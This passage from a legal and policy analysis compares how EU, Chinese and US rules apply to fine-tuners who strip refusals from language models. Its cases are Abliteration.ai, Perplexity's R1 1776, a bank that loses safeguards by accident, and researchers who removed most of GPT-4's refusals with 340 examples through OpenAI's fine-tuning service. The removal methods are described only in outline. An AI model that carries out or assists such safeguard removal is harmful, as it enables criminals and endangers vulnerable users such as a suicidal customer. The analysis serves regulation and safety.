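6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

so a fine-tuner would become a provider at about 1.1 × 10^24. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 examples contained 2,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, some 60,000 times less. EU law doesn't require a model to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square either, so in European terms Perplexity had not removed a safeguard.

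In China, the same change would make the model unfit for a public service. The refusal test has 300 questions, and the model may answer at most 15 of them. If an assessor spreads the questions evenly over the test's 17 kinds of risk, each kind gets about 18. A model that answered every question on just one kind, such as national unity, would therefore fail even if it refused all the others.

Publishing the weights abroad probably did not make Perplexity a provider in China. A Chinese start-up that built a public app on R1 1776 would be a provider, responsible for the app's output even though an American company had retrained the model. The authorities could easily enforce the rules against the start-up, but they could do little to Perplexity except block its services. DeepSeek would remain responsible for its own chatbot, but not for Perplexity's version of the model.

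No American law required the political refusals, and a law that did would probably violate the First Amendment. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. A model that no longer had these faults would do better in that evaluation but would fail a Chinese one.

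Other companies now sell similar models. In July 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing (2026) announced versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B with the political restrictions removed from the weights. It recommends them for journalism, policy research and open-ended analysis, and offers them through its own API and for private use. It also describes them as answering fully "on any topic", which leaves unclear whether they would answer questions about dangerous subjects such as nerve agents.

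A test of political answers can't settle that question, because training meant to remove one kind of refusal may weaken others. A law against removing refusals would be too broad, because it would treat Perplexity's answers about history and Abliteration.ai's help with hacking as the same offence.

### A bank that did not know

In the third case, the fine-tuner removes the refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals in an experiment by training on popular, harmless datasets. A hypothetical bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on customer service transcripts would run the same risk, but no regulator or court appears to have dealt publicly with a business that lost refusals this way.

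A bank's chatbot without safeguards is more likely to harm a customer than to help a criminal, who can find free models without refusals elsewhere. Suppose a man in serious debt mentions suicide and asks about methods. The original model would have directed him to help, but the bank's version answers his question. Somebody could have discovered this before launch by asking the model a few hundred difficult questions.

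In the EU, nobody clearly had a duty to do that. The bank used too little compute to become the provider of a model, and a chatbot for questions about accounts is not normally high-risk. The original developer's duties concern its own model, and it probably does not know that the bank exists. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, says that companies that make open-weight models do not know how people use them. If the bank also let the model help decide who gets a loan, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, but the checks would centre on lending.

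China's rules require the bank to test the model before opening its chatbot to the mainland public, and again after important updates. The general question bank covers violations of other people's rights, so it might expose the harmful answer about suicide, although the refusal test would not have to include a question about suicide. If only the bank's staff used the chatbot, the Interim Measures would not require any of this.

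After the harm, an American court would ask whether a reasonable bank would have tested the model. The bank would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss of safeguards, since researchers have warned of it since 2023. It would also be easy to sue, since it has an address, lawyers and money. But the customer's family would still have to prove that the original model would have answered differently and that the difference contributed to the harm.

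If the bank had fine-tuned the model through the developer's service, the developer could have run the same test. The main question in the last case is whether the developer had a duty to do so.

### GPT-4 retrained on OpenAI's own service

Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-4's refusals with 340 training examples. As customers, they chose only the data, and OpenAI held the weights throughout.

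None of the EU's duties for model providers applied when Zhan and colleagues did this work. If a customer did the same today to a systemic-risk model, the Commission would probably treat the developer as the modifier, because the developer controls the weights. The developer would keep its existing duties, so it would have to assess and reduce the risk from its fine-tuning service. Training a downloaded model on the same 340 examples would probably create no duties for an outsider.

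The Commission decides these cases individually, so a developer could argue that the customer was the real modifier. If that argument succeeded, the altered version would have no provider of its own, because the customer would fall below the compute threshold and the developer would disclaim that version. The Commission has a good reason to reject the argument, since the developer earns money from every answer the model gives.

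Under the Chinese rules, a developer that offered the fine-tuned model to the mainland public through an API would be responsible for its output. A customer that built a public app on it would also be a provider. The Interim Measures do not specify how the two divide responsibility, so that would depend partly on their contract, but neither could use the contract to avoid its obligations to the regulator.

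In the United States, GPT-4 probably used too little training compute to count as a frontier model under SB 53. The developer of a newer model could be covered, and a large developer would have to follow any commitments about fine-tuned versions in its safety framework. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would require developers to do a new risk assessment when they enable a new way to fine-tune. A victim could already sue the company for negligence. The case would be stronger than one against a developer that had only published weights, because the company could have tested the altered model and refused to run it.

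A dishonest customer can also be traced through billing records, unless the payment details are false. Zhan and colleagues were researchers who published their findings, so a rule punishing every customer who removed a model's refusals would have discouraged the work that exposed the weakness.

The table assumes that each model is available in the country concerned and that nobody has yet been harmed, except where it mentions negligence.

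| Case | European Union | China | United States | Easiest party to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration.ai | Too little compute for a new model provider; Z.AI owes safety duties if GLM-5.3 poses systemic risk | Seller must test and file before serving the public | No safety statute covers the removal; negligence claim possible | Abliteration.ai, in the US |
| R1 1776 | No new duties | Public service would fail the refusal test | No breach; the government favours the change | A Chinese business that deploys it |
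| Bank's accidental loss | No clear duty to retest an ordinary chatbot | Bank must test before a public launch | No general duty to retest; negligence claim possible | The bank |
| Closed model altered through its developer's service | Developer probably keeps its existing duties | Developer and any business offering it publicly answer for their services | Large developer must follow its own framework; negligence claim possible | The developer |

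### What each trigger catches

A compute threshold for fine-tuners would cover none of these four changes. European law works in the closed-model case because the developer controls the weights, not because the training used a lot of compute. The threshold would instead burden a company that trained an existing model on trillions of words of Nordic languages, even if the model still refused every request it had refused before.

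Legislators can also keep the original developer responsible when a modification uses little compute, as SB 1047 would have done. If the models had been large enough for the bill to cover, OpenAI would have remained responsible for the altered GPT-4, which seems right. But Z.AI, in China, would have remained responsible for Abliteration.ai's product, and the Californian company that removed the refusals would have had no duties under the bill.

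Measuring the change in risk would bring regulators closer to the problem. A drop in refusals would reveal what Abliteration.ai did and, if someone tested for it, what happened to the bank's chatbot. Whether R1 1776 counted as more dangerous would depend on which refusals the regulator valued. The EU's product liability rules take a product's risk profile into account but exclude changes that the manufacturer foresaw, which could let someone who deliberately removes safeguards escape liability.

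It would also be hard to decide how large a drop in safety should count. In the Japanese audit of small models, a ten-point threshold would have covered the coding model Sushi-Coder but not a model openly advertised as abliterated. That may be the correct result if the law is about danger rather than motive, but it would surprise both fine-tuners, who could not know whether the rule applied to them without testing their models.

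China's rules apply to services offered to the public, a test that is easier to apply because a business knows whether it meets it. The rules cover Abliteration.ai, the bank and anyone who builds a public app on R1 1776, but not a person who uploads weights or a criminal who runs them privately. They also burden harmless products. A museum that fine-tuned a chatbot to talk to visitors about pottery might need at least 3,000 test questions, including some about terrorism and the political system.

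A rule based on intent would spare the museum and the bank. It would be easy to apply to Abliteration.ai, whose advertising describes the removal, and much harder to apply to an uploader who says nothing. If the rule requires only an intention to remove refusals, it also covers Perplexity and academic researchers. If prosecutors have to prove an intention to help criminals, Abliteration.ai can point to its list of respectable customers. The Shanghai court could convict the Alien Chat developers because they had sought to sell obscene chats, a much narrower purpose than making a model answer everything.

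Foreseeability, the test in negligence law, can cover several parties at once. Z.AI could foresee that someone would remove the refusals, and Abliteration.ai can foresee that some customers will be criminals. As Wright notes, Anthropic published a warning in September that state and non-state actors would probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm. That warning makes it harder to claim that such harm was a surprise. The test adds no paperwork for a harmless fine-tune, but a court applies it only after someone is hurt, and the victim must still prove who caused the injury.

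US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks. It would be hard to say whether a company like Abliteration.ai counts as a maker, because it made the version it sells but did not train the model from scratch.

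### Regulating fine-tuners or the original developer

In their 2025 paper on downstream developers, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare several responses to these gaps. A government could regulate fine-tuners directly, or require original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. It could also clarify how negligence law applies to fine-tuners, or publish voluntary guidance. They expect duties on original developers to be necessary, and think duties on fine-tuners may also be justified where fine-tuners could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

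Duties on the original developer fit the closed-model case best, because the developer keeps control of the altered model. A developer that has published its weights has no such control over Abliteration.ai. It could still help the bank by publishing the questions it used to test refusals, so that the bank could rerun them after fine-tuning. The approach depends on regulators being able to enforce these duties, which is a serious limitation for American regulators because so many leading open-weight models are Chinese.

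Direct duties on fine-tuners would apply to Abliteration.ai, but they could also apply to a very large number of other people, since Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models. Registration would be one of the lighter duties. Abliteration.ai could easily register and carry on as before, while a pseudonymous uploader would probably not register at all. Regulators would learn more about honest fine-tuners, but registration would not make anyone safer unless regulators also had a further power, such as ordering a company to check its customers.

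Voluntary guidance costs little and would help the bank, which wants a safe chatbot and may not know that harmless transcripts can weaken refusals. It would not stop a business that removes refusals on purpose. Clarifying negligence law could help with that business. For example, a legislature could provide that a company that deliberately removes safeguards and sells the result cannot blame the original developer for their absence. The victim would still need to show that the model contributed to the harm, and a fine-tuner without money would still be unable to pay damages.

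### Duties on companies that run models

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, recommends obligations that extend along the supply chain to inference providers, companies that run models on computers they control and sell the output. The obligations would cover Abliteration.ai, Multiverse Computing's API and developers that sell fine-tuned closed models, but not someone who only uploads a model file.

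The duties could be fairly modest. A company whose model will help with hacking could be required to verify its customers, keep records for a limited time and cut off people who attack others. OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Security testers would keep their access but lose some privacy. Abliteration.ai would have to give up its promise not to retain anything.

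Such a rule would work better for GLM-5.3 than for a small model that anyone can run at home, because many people who want to misuse GLM-5.3 will have to buy access or rent machines. Some sellers would move to countries without the rule, but a government could still act against those that kept customers or assets within its reach.

The West Point article also recommends testing how well a model resists abliteration before its developer releases the weights. Requiring models to pass such a test would come close to banning open-weight releases, since, according to the article, refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model. Requiring developers to publish the results would be more useful. Buyers and regulators could see how many GPU-hours it took to remove the refusals and what the model could do afterwards, although would-be attackers could see the same figures.

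### A duty to retest

A duty to retest would require whoever changes a model's weights to check its refusals before putting it to use. This would help the bank most. The bank could ask the original model and its own version the same 300 questions, then read every answer that changed from refusal to compliance. One employee could probably do this in a day or two if someone else wrote the questions.

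A duty to retest would change less in the other cases. Abliteration.ai sells a model that doesn't refuse, so it already knows what a retest would show. The duty would matter there only if a poor result obliged the company to act, for example by checking its customers. OpenAI already tests models that customers fine-tune, so a legal duty would mostly prevent it from stopping. For R1 1776, the tester would have to report political refusals separately from refusals to help with weapons, because officials in Beijing and Washington would otherwise interpret the same result in opposite ways.

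A strict pass mark would also produce mistakes. Under the Chinese standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 questions. A model that would refuse 96% of all such questions would still fail about one test in seven by chance, and one that would refuse only 94% would pass more than a quarter of the time. A regulator could reduce both errors by requiring more questions, but this would cost the fine-tuner more. It could also treat a narrow failure as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of a breach.

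Legislators would have to decide who must retest a model and when. A duty that applied to every upload would cover students sharing their homework, and most of them would ignore it. The duty would be easier to enforce if it applied when a business offered the model to customers, as in China, and if the test were shorter for a museum guide than for an assistant that writes code. A business that bought an altered model would also have to test it, since the person who altered it may not have told anyone what they removed.

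The duty would also have to specify what happens after a failed test. If the bank runs the chatbot itself, it can add a filter and should then retest the chatbot with the filter in place. The filter would not help if the bank wanted to publish the weights.
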